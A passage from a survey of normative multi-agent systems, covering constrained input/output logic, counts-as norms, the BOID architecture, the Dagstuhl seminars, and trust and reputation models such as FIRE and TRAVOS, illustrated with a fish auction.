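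The constrained version prevents this. In *Constraints for Input/Output Logics* (2001), Makinson and van der Torre adapted a method from the study of how people should revise their beliefs. The method finds the largest subsets of G whose output is consistent with the facts. Any subset that contains (t, p) outputs p, which contradicts ¬p, so that norm is excluded. The other two norms remain and together output only s, which means that the late payer ought to pay the surcharge.

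| Operation | Duties if he pays on time | Duties if he pays late |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest output | Pay on time, no surcharge | Pay on time, surcharge |
| Reusable output | Pay on time, no surcharge | Pay on time, surcharge, no surcharge |
| Constrained output (either kind) | Pay on time, no surcharge | Surcharge |

The norm (t, p) remains in the rulebook. The calculation sets it aside only to work out what the buyer should do now, and the house can still detect the violation by comparing the unconstrained output with the facts.

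One weakness of this method that Makinson and van der Torre acknowledge is that its answer depends on how the rules are worded. Suppose the house writes "pay on time and collect the fish by evening" as a single norm. If the buyer pays late, the method drops the whole norm, including his duty to collect the fish. If the house writes two norms, that duty survives. Splitting every rule into its smallest parts would fix this example, but they say that it "looks suspiciously like hacking". Splitting also causes trouble in the cottage example. When the ban on fences and dogs is a single norm, the method gives one answer, that an owner with a dog must have a fence and a sign. When the ban is split in two, the method gives two conflicting answers, one requiring a fence and the other forbidding it.

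A second difficulty is deciding when to apply the constraint. Makinson and van der Torre suggest that it may be appropriate to cut back the norms if the violation is unalterable, but not if someone can still correct it. A missed deadline is unalterable. A seller whose good and poor fish are in the same lot can still separate them before the bidding, so software that dropped the rule on lots at that point would excuse him too early. The input ¬p does not distinguish these cases, so the designer has to specify whether the violation can still be corrected.

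### What counts as a bid

Before the house can demand payment, it has to establish that the buyer has bought something, but physically he only pressed a button. A constitutive norm makes pressing the button count as a purchase. The philosopher John Searle argued that people construct social reality out of such norms, and the *Handbook* gives the examples of making a binding contract and scoring a touchdown in American football. Constitutive norms make these actions possible, whereas obligations and prohibitions regulate behaviour that could exist without them.

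In 1996 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot developed a logic for this relation, with a connective, A ⇒ₛ B, which means that A counts as B in institution s. When A is an agent's action, the formula expresses the agent's institutional power to bring about B, because under the institution's rules the agent's doing A counts as its bringing about B. Artikis and colleagues, including Sergot, give the example of banging a table with a wooden mallet, which closes a meeting only if the chairperson does it.

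Artikis and colleagues used this idea in their specification of open agent societies, which separates four questions about any action. The first is whether the agent is physically capable of it. A buyer whose device has a flat battery, for example, can't send a bid. The second is whether the agent has the institutional power to make the action effective. They call an action valid if the agent has this power, so an invalid bid can be sent but leaves the price unchanged. The third is whether the agent has permission, and the fourth is what sanction follows if it acts without permission or neglects an obligation.

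Some societies permit agents to use every power they have, but others may forbid a valid act. In that case, as in the OCeAN framework, the act takes effect and is also a violation. If the specification had only one category of "allowed" actions, the designer would have to either cancel a valid but forbidden sale or ignore the breach.

Sanctions can also change an agent's powers. In one of their examples, an auction house punishes people who bid out of turn by removing their power to enter other auctions. The distinction also separates two ways to regiment a rule. The house can physically block the forbidden bid, or it can change the definition of a valid bid so that the forbidden one has no effect. Artikis and colleagues include sanctions in their specifications because they think opportunities for effective regimentation are usually very limited.

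Artikis and colleagues tested the approach on a version of the contract-net protocol, an established procedure for assigning tasks to agents. A "cartographer" asks "explorers" for bids to survey a region for oil and awards the work to one. The winner must report its results, and the cartographer must then pay. They wrote these rules in two formal languages, each with software that can run them. Given the starting position and a list of events, the software computes every agent's current powers, permissions, obligations and sanctions. It needs only events that an outsider could observe, which matters in an open system because nobody can inspect the agents' reasoning.

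### What the logic settles

With a rulebook in one of these formal languages, a program can check whether the norms are consistent, what follows from them and whether anyone has violated them. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2018), in *Norm Specification and Verification in Multi-Agent Systems*, review how designers make such checks on whole systems. One way is to write norms in temporal logic, which describes sequences of events. The rule on payment could be

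G(win → (¬deadline U pay))

where G means "at every moment" and U means "until". It requires that whenever the buyer wins, the deadline does not arrive before he has paid. The sequence "win, deadline, pay" therefore violates it, while "win, pay, deadline" does not. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system, can search for violations before the auction opens. It can also test whether enforcing the norms would achieve some objective, such as every fisherman getting his money. Richer languages can express more kinds of norm, but the checking then takes more computation.

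The logic can also help with changes to the rules. Makinson and van der Torre distinguish actions that a code merely fails to forbid from those it explicitly permits, and they define a form of permission as a tool for legislators. Suppose the house explicitly permits buyers to walk among the boxes before the sale, and someone proposes to close the floor until bidding starts. The ban would commit the house to forbidding something it has explicitly permitted, and the logic reveals the conflict before the ban takes effect.

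None of these checks determines which norms the house should have. A rulebook that forbade newcomers to bid could still be consistent, with clear consequences and easily detected violations. Even the objective that a model checker tests comes from the designer. Artikis and colleagues leave the content of permissions, obligations and sanctions to each application, and ask only that no agent be both forbidden and obliged to do the same thing at the same time. Makinson and van der Torre give logic the modest task of "secretarial assistant" to a set of norms. It prepares the information that goes in and unpacks what comes out, but does not choose the norms.

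There is a good case for a logic that does not favor particular norms. Makinson and van der Torre point out that people can judge a norm by other norms, as when they assess a law morally. A logic that favored certain norms would be less useful for this, because people need a neutral account of what both the law and the moral code require. Fishermen and buyers who disagree about whether a surcharge is fair can still use the same program to find out who owes it. Boella and colleagues also wanted a theory of norms independent of any particular domain, partly because rules written as special constraints for one application do not specify what happens after a violation.

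The neutrality extends to the content of norms, but it is not complete. A seller who has promised the same box to two buyers seems to have two duties that he cannot both perform. D makes such a conflict impossible in SDL, and the *Handbook* devotes a chapter to logics that allow it. Constrained output does not assume that duties never conflict, but someone still has to decide how to divide the rules and which violations count as unalterable. Makinson and van der Torre concede that these questions may have no unique answer in purely formal terms. A designer who answers them is deciding what a late payer owes, and needs a reason that the logic cannot provide.

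A buyer's bidding program may correctly derive that it owes a surcharge and still prefer to keep the money. To predict its behaviour, a designer also needs a model of how an agent weighs an obligation against its own desires.

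## Agents that decide whether to follow norms, and the Dagstuhl seminars

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi, two cognitive scientists working in Rome, built their theory of norms around an agent's decision whether to follow them. In *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995) they argued that norms work through the minds of a society's members. A theory of norms therefore has to describe what an agent believes and wants when it encounters a norm.

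Suppose the auctioneer at Blanes tells a new buyer that winners pay before they leave. The buyer has to recognise this as a norm rather than the auctioneer's own wish or a remark about what people usually do. He also has to believe that it applies to him. A tourist watching the sale may recognise the same norm and rightly believe that it applies to other people. The buyer may then adopt the norm, making payment one of his goals because he believes the norm requires it, or he may decline. Even if he adopts it, he may act on a stronger goal instead.

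This account distinguishes between buyers who look the same from outside. One pays because he has adopted the norm, and another pays because the cashier is standing in the doorway. A platform such as AMELI would record the same payment from both, but only the first will pay when the cashier is not there. The account also distinguishes between reasons for not paying. A buyer who has never heard of the rule needs information, one who thinks it applies only to strangers needs a clearer rule, and one who understands it but leaves without paying needs a reason to pay.

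In *Deliberate Normative Agents*, Castelfranchi, Dignum and colleagues (2000) turned these ideas into a software design. They claimed that a society can benefit from agents that break norms intelligently as well as from agents that follow them. Their agent stores norms explicitly, can learn them from other agents, and uses them as "meta-goals", which are goals about its own reasoning. The norm on payment influences which goals the agent considers and selects, and which plans it makes to reach them, rather than directly triggering a payment. For instance, when a buyer's program compares ways out of the hall, the norm counts against any route that avoids the cash desk.

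### One decision under two orderings

Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001), in *The BOID Architecture*, specified how to calculate such a choice. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Beliefs describe how the agent expects the world to be. Obligations are motives from outside the agent, desires are its own motives, and intentions are the results of its earlier decisions. The paper lists fifteen types of conflict within and between these components, such as a clash between a duty to be honest and a duty to be polite.

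An agent's type is the order in which its components overrule each other. Four components can be ordered in 24 ways, but the paper considers only the six that put beliefs first, because an agent whose desires overruled its beliefs would be engaging in wishful thinking. An agent is "social" if its obligations overrule its desires, and "selfish" if the reverse is true.

Each component contains rules of the form a ↪ x, meaning "if a, then x, unless the agent has already accepted the opposite of x". The agent starts from what it observes and applies the highest-ranking rule that can still add something. After each addition from any component other than beliefs, it returns to its beliefs to work out the consequences. When no rule can add anything more, a planner uses the resulting set of statements, called an extension, to choose the actions.

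Take a buyer who has won a box of hake for 21 euros and sees that nobody is watching the exit. He has these rules:

- Beliefs: pay ↪ ¬keep, and keep ↪ ¬pay (he cannot both pay and keep the 21 euros)
- Obligation: win ↪ pay
- Desire: win ↪ keep

| Step | Social buyer (obligations before desires) | Selfish buyer (desires before obligations) |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | win | win |
| Highest-ranking motive | The obligation adds "pay" | The desire adds "keep" |
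| Return to beliefs | They add "¬keep" | They add "¬pay" |
| Remaining motive | The desire fails, since "¬keep" already holds | The obligation fails, since "¬pay" already holds |
| Outcome | He pays | He leaves without paying |

Both buyers know the norm and know that it applies to them, and they have the same desire for money. Only the order differs.

An agent's intentions can also lead it to break a norm. Suppose the buyer has already decided to leave straight after the sale to catch a ferry, and has no time to queue at the cash desk. If his intentions rank above his obligations, he will leave without paying, even if his obligations rank above his desires. Broersen and colleagues call such an agent "simple-minded" or "stable" because it keeps to its plans until something makes it reconsider them. A designer who sees only the unpaid bill cannot tell this buyer from the selfish one.

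A weakness of the fixed order is that a surcharge for late payment cannot deter the selfish buyer, however large it is. When the house adds the obligation ¬pay ↪ surcharge, the buyer derives that he owes the surcharge only after he has decided not to pay.

Broersen and colleagues discuss this problem using an example from Dignum and others. Al owes one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. If he does not intend to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but if Al says nothing, people will think he is unreliable, so he ought to consider the duty to tell Bob before he chooses. The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete extensions, and a separate component selects one. The buyer would compare a future in which he pays with one in which he keeps the 21 euros and owes a surcharge. This is a better model of deliberation, but the selecting component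 now needs a standard for choosing between extensions.

Agents that decide whether to follow norms also need more computation. The 2008 editorial by Boella and colleagues describes Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo's version of the architecture in defeasible logic, a logic for rules with exceptions in which computation normally grows in proportion to the number of rules. Resolving conflicts for social agents took far more computation once the system also had to decide which side effects an agent intends. In 2012, Natasha Alechina argued that norm-aware agents were still difficult to program because the usual languages had little support for reasoning about obligations, sanctions and deadlines. She ruled out having agents calculate the schedule that minimises their sanctions, since the computation grows exponentially. *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022) extended the architecture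 to agents that reason about which future goals to adopt.

### Norms without a legislator

In all these designs, somebody gives the agent its norms, but Conte's group also wanted to know how new norms arise. *07122 Abstracts Collection* (Boella, Verhagen and van der Torre, 2007) includes a description of EMIL, a three-year project funded by the European Commission to build a simulator of norm innovation. The project's premise was that norms emerge from what individuals do and then "immerge" into their minds, changing what they do next.

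*09121 Abstracts Collection* (Boella, Noriega and colleagues, 2009) summarises simulations that Giulia Andrighetto, Conte and two colleagues reported on this question in 2009. The agents had a module for recognising norms and could move among several social settings. The experimenters then introduced a barrier that stopped this movement, which made it easier for new norms to appear. Cut off from the other settings, agents formed new beliefs about what was obligatory and generated new norms from them, regardless of which actions were most frequent.

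This result supports Conte and Castelfranchi's view over the simpler idea that a norm is just what most people do. But the experimenters had built the ability to recognise norms into the agents, so the simulation cannot explain where that ability comes from. It also doesn't show whether the new norms were any good.

Game theorists instead explain emergence by treating a norm as one of several stable outcomes of a game, such as everyone driving on the right. Max Knobbout pointed out in 2012 that this approach does not explain where the agents' preferences come from. Javier Morales, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Marc Esteva kept a legislator but had it learn which norms are needed. The legislator proposes a norm whenever a conflict occurs. If agents then keep breaking the norm and no conflict follows, it treats this as evidence that the norm is unnecessary.

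### Five seminars at Dagstuhl

Researchers brought many of these ideas together at five seminars on normative multiagent systems, held between 2007 and 2018 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre that hosts week-long meetings of computer scientists. Harko Verhagen or Leendert van der Torre helped organise each one, so the programmes are better evidence of how a core group saw the subject than of how the whole field did.

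According to the invitation to the 2007 seminar, many researchers were developing their own ad hoc theories because they lacked a common one. After four days, the participants agreed on a new definition that emphasised mechanisms for creating, changing and enforcing norms. In the 2008 editorial, Boella and colleagues described this as a move from a legal to an "interactionist" view. In the legal view, norms are imposed from above, and agents often obey because of sanctions and can make their own rules mostly by signing contracts. The interactionist view holds that norms emerge from agents' interactions, and that agents conform because their goals happen to coincide, because they feel part of a group, or because they share its members' values.

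Interest at the seminar had moved far from settings like the fish auction. In a vote on future applications, over half the participants preferred social ones such as Second Life, an online world where people meet through animated figures. Fewer than a fifth chose electronic commerce run by centralised electronic institutions.

The editorial's main example came from EverQuest, an online game by Sony. Its designers had meant a monster called the Sleeper to be unkillable. Nearly 200 players from three guilds put aside their differences and almost killed it before Sony stepped in to save it. The next day, Sony let them kill it. Nobody at Sony had planned this alliance, which formed partly because the game presented the task as impossible. A designer who relies on regimentation has to expect this kind of response.

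Boella and colleagues then set ten challenges, each calling for tools for agent programmers. Agents should be able to recognise, create and communicate norms, and to remove redundant ones. They need ways to enforce norms, but also enough autonomy to break a norm in circumstances it was not made for. Other challenges are to build organisations, to settle conflicts between norms, and to decide whether a new case falls under an old concept, such as whether a digital signature counts as a signature. Agents may also want to give up some of their choice, as when a player lets her avatar follow a dress code automatically. The last two challenges are conviviality, which means making sure that people can still enjoy each other's company under the rules, and the legal responsibility of agents and their owners.

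This editorial mentions shared values only as one reason for conforming to norms. It also describes a possible future level of development at which norms create "a new moral reality", and distinguishes this from machine ethics, the study of ethical decisions by machines.

The 2009 seminar included work on virtual worlds. Stephen Cranefield and Guannan Li presented a tool that notified Second Life users when other people met or violated their expectations. Other speakers discussed programming languages for norms, compliance checking and how robust a system is when some agents disobey. Guido Boella and two colleagues offered ten guidelines for using norms in computer science. No talk's title mentioned values, although one talk on tacit agreements assumed that the parties shared a value of non-hostility.

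The word "values" first appeared in a title in 2012, when Gennaro Di Tosto gave a talk called "Using Values in Normative Multi-Agent Systems" at that year's seminar (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues 2012). He described values as dispositions to choose one state of the world over another, and thought they could help with changing norms and resolving conflicts between them. Emiliano Lorini spoke on moral agency and the difference between desires and moral values, which he said deontic logicians and agent researchers had studied far less than philosophers had. Frank Dignum asked whether agents in a normative system should have value systems at all. He also asked why normative systems are better than systems designed without norms. Without a standard way of implementing norms, he said, it was difficult to predict how normative systems would behave, so nobody could yet show that they behaved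 better.

Seven working groups met that week on topics from logic and computation to compliance and simulation. They drafted chapters for a volume, published in 2013, on the state and prospects of the field.

The 2015 seminar had three themes: social computing, governance and agreement technologies. Joris Hulstijn argued that software for following norms works only in the right organisation, where the people in power are accountable. He drew on cases of failed governance and recommended building opposition into the structure. Chopra, van der Torre and colleagues (2015) explain in the seminar report that each subgroup was to write a chapter for a *Handbook of Normative Multiagent Systems*, covering the history, established techniques, open problems and applications. They hoped to send the book to College Publications within a year, and it appeared in 2018.

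Dastani, Dix and colleagues (2018), in *Normative Multi-Agent Systems (Dagstuhl Seminar 18171)*, report that the fifth seminar focused on the responsibility of autonomous systems. If a system lets agents violate norms and then sanctions them, someone has to establish which agent or group is accountable. The working group on responsibility was the largest, and its members started from such different assumptions that the group later split up to discuss separate examples.

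The 2018 seminar was the first to have a working group on ethics and values, alongside groups on new logics and machine learning. Eleven years earlier, values had come up only in passing, to explain why agents obey, but now they were a topic for a quarter of the working groups. Dastani and colleagues record the group's view that values add a layer to reasoning about norms, with questions such as how acceptable it is to violate a given norm. The group also drafted a paper called "The Value(s) of Water".

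In August 2026, Dagstuhl's list of related seminars ended with the 2018 meeting. It did not include "Normative Reasoning for AI", a seminar on a similar subject that the centre hosted in 2023.

### Grounds for choosing

An agent that can choose whether to obey needs some basis for the choice. Sanctions are the obvious candidate. Suppose the house catches a proportion q of the buyers who leave without paying, and charges them the 21 euros plus a fine of 30. A buyer who cares only about money then compares two costs:

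- paying: 21 euros
- leaving: 51 × q euros on average

He pays only if q is above about 0.41. If the house catches three in ten, leaving costs him 15.30 euros on average, so he leaves. A higher fine would lower the threshold, but whether he paid would still depend on how closely the house watched him.

Sanjay Modgil and Michael Luck proposed a subtler use of sanctions at the 2009 seminar. They thought a system may suffer if each agent alone decides whether to comply, or if every norm is rigidly enforced. In their framework, agents argue about whether a reward or punishment is strong enough to motivate a particular agent. The framework can therefore account for a fine that worries a poor buyer but not a rich one. But the arguments for and against compliance are all about rewards and punishments, so a buyer who expects neither has no arguments to weigh.

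A fine also applies equally to good and bad violations. A buyer who runs out because a porter has collapsed and needs a doctor faces the same penalty as a thief. The simple BOID ordering doesn't help, because it ranks obligations against desires only as whole classes. Castelfranchi and colleagues wanted agents to break norms intelligently, which requires an agent to know what a norm is for.

Whoever revises the norms has the same need. According to the 2008 editorial, a rising number of violations is typically a reason to change or remove a norm rather than enforce it harder. This may be sound advice for a dress code in Second Life. At Blanes, however, it would mean that the more fish people sold on the quay, the stronger the case for permitting such sales, which the fishermen as a group want to prevent. Nobody can decide from the number of violations whether to keep the ban unless someone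 has also stated what it protects.

A designer could avoid the difficulty by making every agent social, so that it always puts its obligations first, and leaving the reasons for the norms to the people who write them. This is probably enough for a single auction house with sensible rules. It is much riskier in an open system, because a social agent will obey the rules of whatever group it joins. One speaker at the 2015 seminar discussed the norms of criminal organisations, which also depend on members who reliably follow their rules.

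The view that norms work through minds persuasively explains how agents come to obey or disobey. It is incomplete as a design because it leaves open how an agent's motives should be ordered, and in BOID the programmer sets the order. The interactionists' other grounds for conforming, such as belonging to a group or sharing its values, could fill part of this gap, but they only list these grounds in their editorial and do not model them. They also observe that blame and spontaneous exclusion often make formal sanctions unnecessary. A market that relied on blame and exclusion would need no officials to punish the buyer who walked out, but the other traders would have to find out what he had done.

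## Trust and reputation: control by the agents themselves

Traders who learn of a cheat can punish him by refusing to deal with him again, as long as they have others to trade with. In *Simulated social control for secure Internet commerce*, Rasmusson and Janson (1996) proposed protecting open electronic markets this way, so that the participants would handle security themselves instead of relying on an outside authority.

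The case for this form of social control is strongest where the law is of little use. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, observe that in online trade it is often unclear which country's courts are responsible, and that going to court often costs more than the contract is worth. The prospect of a bad record can deter a seller from cheating even without a court, because he would lose future business. Suppose he earns 2 euros on each honest sale and could gain 21 euros by taking a payment and delivering nothing. If exposure would lose him 20 later sales, he gives up 40 euros to gain 21. If he plans to leave the market after five more sales, he gives up only 10 euros, so cheating is profitable. The political scientist Robert Axelrod called this influence of later dealings on present ones the "shadow of the future".

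### An agent's own trust and other people's reports

An agent that chooses its partners needs some way to judge them. Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, complained that people used the word "trust" loosely and defined it in many ways. He proposed a formal version that programmers can build into an agent, which then chooses partners by how much it trusts them. He also gave agents different dispositions, so two agents can draw different conclusions from the same history. An optimist judges a trader by the best of their past dealings, a pessimist by the worst, and a realist by something in between.

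Some later researchers treated trust as a probability. In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) define it as one agent's estimate of how likely another is to perform a particular action. The first agent makes this estimate before it can check whether the other has acted, in a situation where the answer affects what it will do. Reputation is the collective opinion of others about an agent. A buyer who has bought from a fisherman ten times can base his trust on his own experience, but a buyer who arrived this morning has to ask others about the fisherman.

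Rosaria Conte and Mario Paolucci also distinguished what people believe about someone from what they merely pass on. A trader can truthfully report that a fisherman has a bad reputation without believing that he deserves it. Gossip can spread quickly, even when it is false, because nobody has to vouch for it.

### A rating from past dealings

Jøsang and Ismail's formula turns a record into a number:

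rating = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are the numbers of satisfactory and unsatisfactory dealings. The formula comes from a standard statistical method for estimating an unknown probability. Before any dealings, the method treats every level of reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It updates these probabilities after each dealing, and the rating is the average level of reliability, weighted by them. The added 1 and 2 have the same effect as starting everyone with one good and one bad dealing.

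| Record | Calculation | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 8 good, 2 bad | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| No dealings yet | 1/2 | 0.50 |

The last two rows show that a trader with a rating of 0.25 can double it by leaving and coming back under a new name.

The rating also does not show how much evidence it is based on. A newcomer and a trader with 50 good and 50 bad dealings both get 0.5, although the second trader's reliability is much more certain. Teacy and colleagues therefore add a confidence measure, the probability that a trader's true reliability lies within a chosen distance of the rating. With a distance of 0.1, confidence is 0.2 for the newcomer and about 0.96 for the second trader.

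People also change, so Jøsang and Ismail give old feedback less weight. If each sale counts half as much as the one after it, a seller with eight good sales followed by two bad ones falls from 0.75 to about 0.37. This exposes a seller who has started to cheat, but it also lets a bad seller recover just as quickly. Eight bad sales followed by two good ones earn a rating of about 0.62, compared with 0.25 under the plain formula.

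### Relations, roles, references and witnesses

Buyers in a large market often have no experience of a seller, so later models used other evidence. ReGreT, which Jordi Sabater and Carles Sierra developed in the early 2000s at the institute that built the electronic institutions, uses social relations. It accounts for a witness's connection to the seller, since a business partner may overstate the seller's merits and a rival may understate them, and for the reputation of the seller's associates. For direct experience, it keeps separate ratings for matters such as price, quality and delivery, and gives recent ones more weight.

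Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2004), in *FIRE*, adopted ReGreT's method for direct experience and added three other sources of information. The first is a set of rules about roles, written by the agent's owner. In one of their examples, a buyer expects an ordinary seller to deliver slightly lower quality than agreed, but holds this belief weakly. The second is witnesses. The agent finds them by asking its acquaintances, who may refer it to their own acquaintances. The third is certified references, which a seller collects from past customers and shows to new ones. A seller will show only its best references, so they probably make it look better than it is, but they are available even when the buyer has just arrived and knows nobody.

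FIRE combines the four scores, each between −1 and +1, in a weighted average. Each weight is the importance the owner gives the source, multiplied by the reliability of the evidence. Suppose witnesses give a seller 0.2 and its references give it 0.8, both with a reliability of 0.6. If the owner gives witnesses an importance of 1 and references 0.5, their weights are 0.6 and 0.3, and the seller's combined score is (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 0.9 = 0.4.

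Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 55 ordinary, 25 erratic and 10 bad. Each trust model guided 500 consumers, and up to ten consumers joined and left in every round. Agents using FIRE gained about 40% more utility than agents using SPORAS, an earlier model that treats all ratings alike. Agents that chose at random did worst. Part of FIRE's lead came from the design of the test. Service got worse with distance, so a consumer's own experience was a better guide than the ratings of consumers elsewhere, and FIRE gives it more weight. Every agent in the test also reported honestly.

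Teacy and colleagues designed TRAVOS for witnesses who may not be honest. A buyer with too little experience of a seller asks others for their records. For each witness, it then looks up what happened on earlier occasions when that witness gave a similar opinion. The resulting probability that the witness is accurate, ρ, determines how far to believe the new opinion:

adjusted rating = 0.5 + ρ × (reported rating − 0.5)

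Suppose a witness rates a seller at 0.9. The buyer has followed ten similar reports from this witness, and nine of those dealings went well. TRAVOS then estimates ρ, the probability that the report is accurate, at about 0.68, and the buyer adjusts the rating from 0.9 to 0.77. If only three had gone well, ρ would be almost zero, and the buyer would give the report practically no weight. TRAVOS also counts fewer of the dealings that an unreliable witness claims, because a liar could otherwise outweigh everyone else by inventing thousands.

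The test used 20 witnesses and 101 providers with reliabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. Lying witnesses reported the reverse of what they had found, such as 0.9 for a provider with a reliability of 0.1. As a benchmark, a buyer who assumed 0.5 for every provider would be wrong by about 0.25 on average. When half the witnesses lied, TRAVOS was more accurate than this benchmark, and it improved as the buyer learned whom to ignore. When all 20 lied, it was less accurate than the benchmark. In a further test with half the witnesses lying, buyers who combined reports with their own experience were for a time less accurate than buyers who used experience alone. Buyers needed more than ten past dealings with each witness to identify the liars, and twenty were enough.

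Both tests show that agents can find good partners. They provide no evidence that reputation makes bad partners behave better, because the providers never responded to their ratings. Jøsang, Ismail and Boyd (2007) describe the incentive for good behaviour as a natural side effect of rating systems, but a simulation can only show this effect if its providers can change their behaviour.

Both teams also built their own tests. To compare models on a common test, researchers created the Agent Reputation and Trust (ART) testbed and held competitions on it from 2006. Agents played art appraisers who each knew some periods of painting well and could buy opinions on the rest from rivals, who might lie. Accurate appraisals attracted clients, and the agent with the most money at the end won. A Southampton team that included Teacy, Huynh and Jennings won in 2006. An agent's final total also depended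 on how much it spent on its own appraisals and how it treated rivals who wanted opinions, so a win was evidence for the agent's whole strategy and only indirectly for its trust model.

### Gossip and the cost of keeping a norm

Castelfranchi and Conte, whose theory of norms starts from the agent's decision to follow them, asked instead whether reputation could protect agents who follow a norm from those who exploit them. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998), in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance*, studied this in a simulation in which agents compete for food. Hales (2002), in *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms*, later rebuilt the model and described it in detail.

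Fifty agents move around a grid of 100 squares that always contains 25 items of food. Eating takes time, and a stronger neighbour can attack an eater and take the food. An attack costs each side 4 units of energy, and a meal provides 20. Each item of food belongs to whichever agent was nearest when it appeared. The agents follow one of three strategies:

- Blind agents attack any neighbour who has food.
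- Strategic agents attack only if the neighbour is not stronger.
- Normative agents also leave a neighbour alone if the food belongs to it.

Agents do well when they all follow the norm. A population of normative agents ended with a total strength of 5,585, compared with 4,727 for strategic agents and 4,287 for blind agents, and had about a third as many attacks as the blind population. But when half the agents were strategic, these "cheaters" did more than twice as well as the norm followers, who spared others but were not spared in return.

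Castelfranchi and colleagues then let norm followers remember who had robbed them of their own food. Norm followers stopped respecting a known cheater's property and attacked the cheater whenever it was not stronger than they were. In a further version, they also shared their lists of cheaters with neighbours they had no reason to distrust. The table gives the final strength of each half of the population.

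| What norm followers can do | Original: cheaters | Original: norm followers | Hales: cheaters | Hales: norm followers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond keeping the norm | 5,897 | 2,634 | 5,384 | 2,800 |
| Remember who robbed them | 5,973 | 3,764 | 5,329 | 2,870 |
| Also share what they know | 4,968 | 4,734 | 4,317 | 3,880 |

Castelfranchi and colleagues concluded that gossip may be what makes keeping a norm competitive with breaking it. Hales's replication, in which agents act one after another instead of all at once, supports this more clearly than the original does. Private memory closed about a third of the gap between norm followers and cheaters in the original, but hardly any of it in the replication. Sharing information nearly closed the gap in one version and greatly reduced it in the other. Gossip lets one victim warn the other norm followers, who would otherwise each have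 to be robbed by a cheater before recognising him.

Even so, the norm followers did not overtake the cheaters in either version of this experiment. They also had an advantage that real traders lack, because the model assumes, as Hales notes, that all reports are reliable. In the model, an agent with a bad reputation keeps it whatever it does afterwards.

Hales then let the agents judge whole groups, so that one attack gave every member of the attacker's group a bad reputation. This worked better than judging individuals if each group contained only cheaters or only norm followers. With the population in two such groups, norm followers ended at 4,559 and cheaters at 3,730. When he swapped a single agent between the groups, norm followers lost their advantage and ended at 3,993, against 4,146 for cheaters. The one cheater among the norm followers discredited them all. Other norm followers then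 attacked them, and each attack made the attacker's group look bad too. By the end almost every agent behaved like a cheater, although half had started out following the norm.

### Attacks on ratings, and the replies

The simplest attack is to rejoin under a new name. One defence is to give newcomers a low rating, for instance by starting everyone with one good and three bad dealings instead of one of each. A newcomer then gets 0.25 and the trader with 2 good and 8 bad dealings gets 0.21, so he gains little by rejoining. However, honest newcomers then need eight good dealings to reach 0.75, instead of two under the original formula. Some will never get that far if buyers avoid anyone with a low rating.

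Another reply is to make identities hard to replace, as the auction house at Blanes does when it registers buyers and checks their credit. This is fairer to newcomers, but someone has to run the register. FIRE's references also need outside support, since Huynh and colleagues assume a security system that stops sellers from tampering with them. Agents then still need an authority to establish who they are, though not one to judge their conduct.

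A cheat can also use many false identities, which is known as a Sybil attack. If the trader with 2 good and 8 bad dealings opens enough accounts to file 20 false reports of good ones, his rating rises from 0.25 to 0.72, almost that of the honest trader. Some systems discard reports that differ sharply from the majority, but this makes matters worse when the false accounts are the majority. TRAVOS instead weights each witness's report by that witness's record. A witness with no record gets a ρ of 0.2 under the five-band division that Teacy and colleagues illustrate, so the buyer would treat its report of 0.9 as 0.58. Such a report still carries a little weight, so many new accounts together can mislead the buyer.

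Collusion between real people is harder to detect. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for 135,805 dollars. Two of them had good ratings, built up by praising each other and making some honest sales. The sale failed because the buyer became suspicious and withdrew just before the purchase, not because a formula detected the fraud.

Weighting feedback by the value of the sale would have reduced the effect of the honest sales on the rating, if those sales were small. A seller with 20 good sales of 10 euros has a rating of 0.95 under the plain formula. If a 100-euro sale counts as one dealing and smaller sales count in proportion, the same record counts as two dealings and the rating is 0.75. Weighting helps less against mutual praise unless the market charges a fee on every sale, because friends can otherwise invent expensive sales to each other.

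Ordinary users distort ratings too. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* (Yu and Singh, 2002) cites a study by Paul Resnick and others which found that eBay ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' ratings of sellers also closely matched sellers' ratings of buyers, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. A cheated buyer who expects retaliation may not leave a rating, so later buyers don't see the complaint in the seller's record.

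Each defence against an attack makes the models more complicated. Marsh later complained in *And so, to Calculations* that models of trust and reputation had become indecipherable to anyone without a doctorate in mathematics. This is a practical problem for social control, because a trader who can't work out why his rating fell doesn't know what to do differently.

### What the raters care about

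Even with honest witnesses and permanent identities, a rating measures only how well someone met the raters' standard. Jøsang and Ismail accept this, writing that nobody has a reputation "from an objective viewpoint", only in the eyes of those who gave the feedback. TRAVOS counts a transaction as a success if the other agent fulfilled its contract, whatever the contract was for. Teacy and colleagues note that combining reports this way also assumes that witnesses all judge success as the buyer does.

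Suppose the buyers at Blanes secretly agree never to bid more than 15 euros for a box of hake, and rate each other on whether they keep to it. A buyer who has kept the agreement eight times out of ten has a rating of 0.75, and one who has usually bid what the fish was worth has a rating of 0.25. The others then refuse to share transport with the second buyer or resell to him. Even though the ratings are accurate and the witnesses are honest, the system enforces a norm that denies the fishermen a fair price.

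Sales on the quay raise a related problem, because the people they harm do not give ratings. A buyer who gets good fish at a low price, without tax or commission, has good reason to rate the fisherman highly. The other fishermen lose when trade moves out of the hall, but they cannot rate the seller because they took no part in the deal. The market could let fishermen rate each other as well, but someone would have to decide whose ratings count and for how much.

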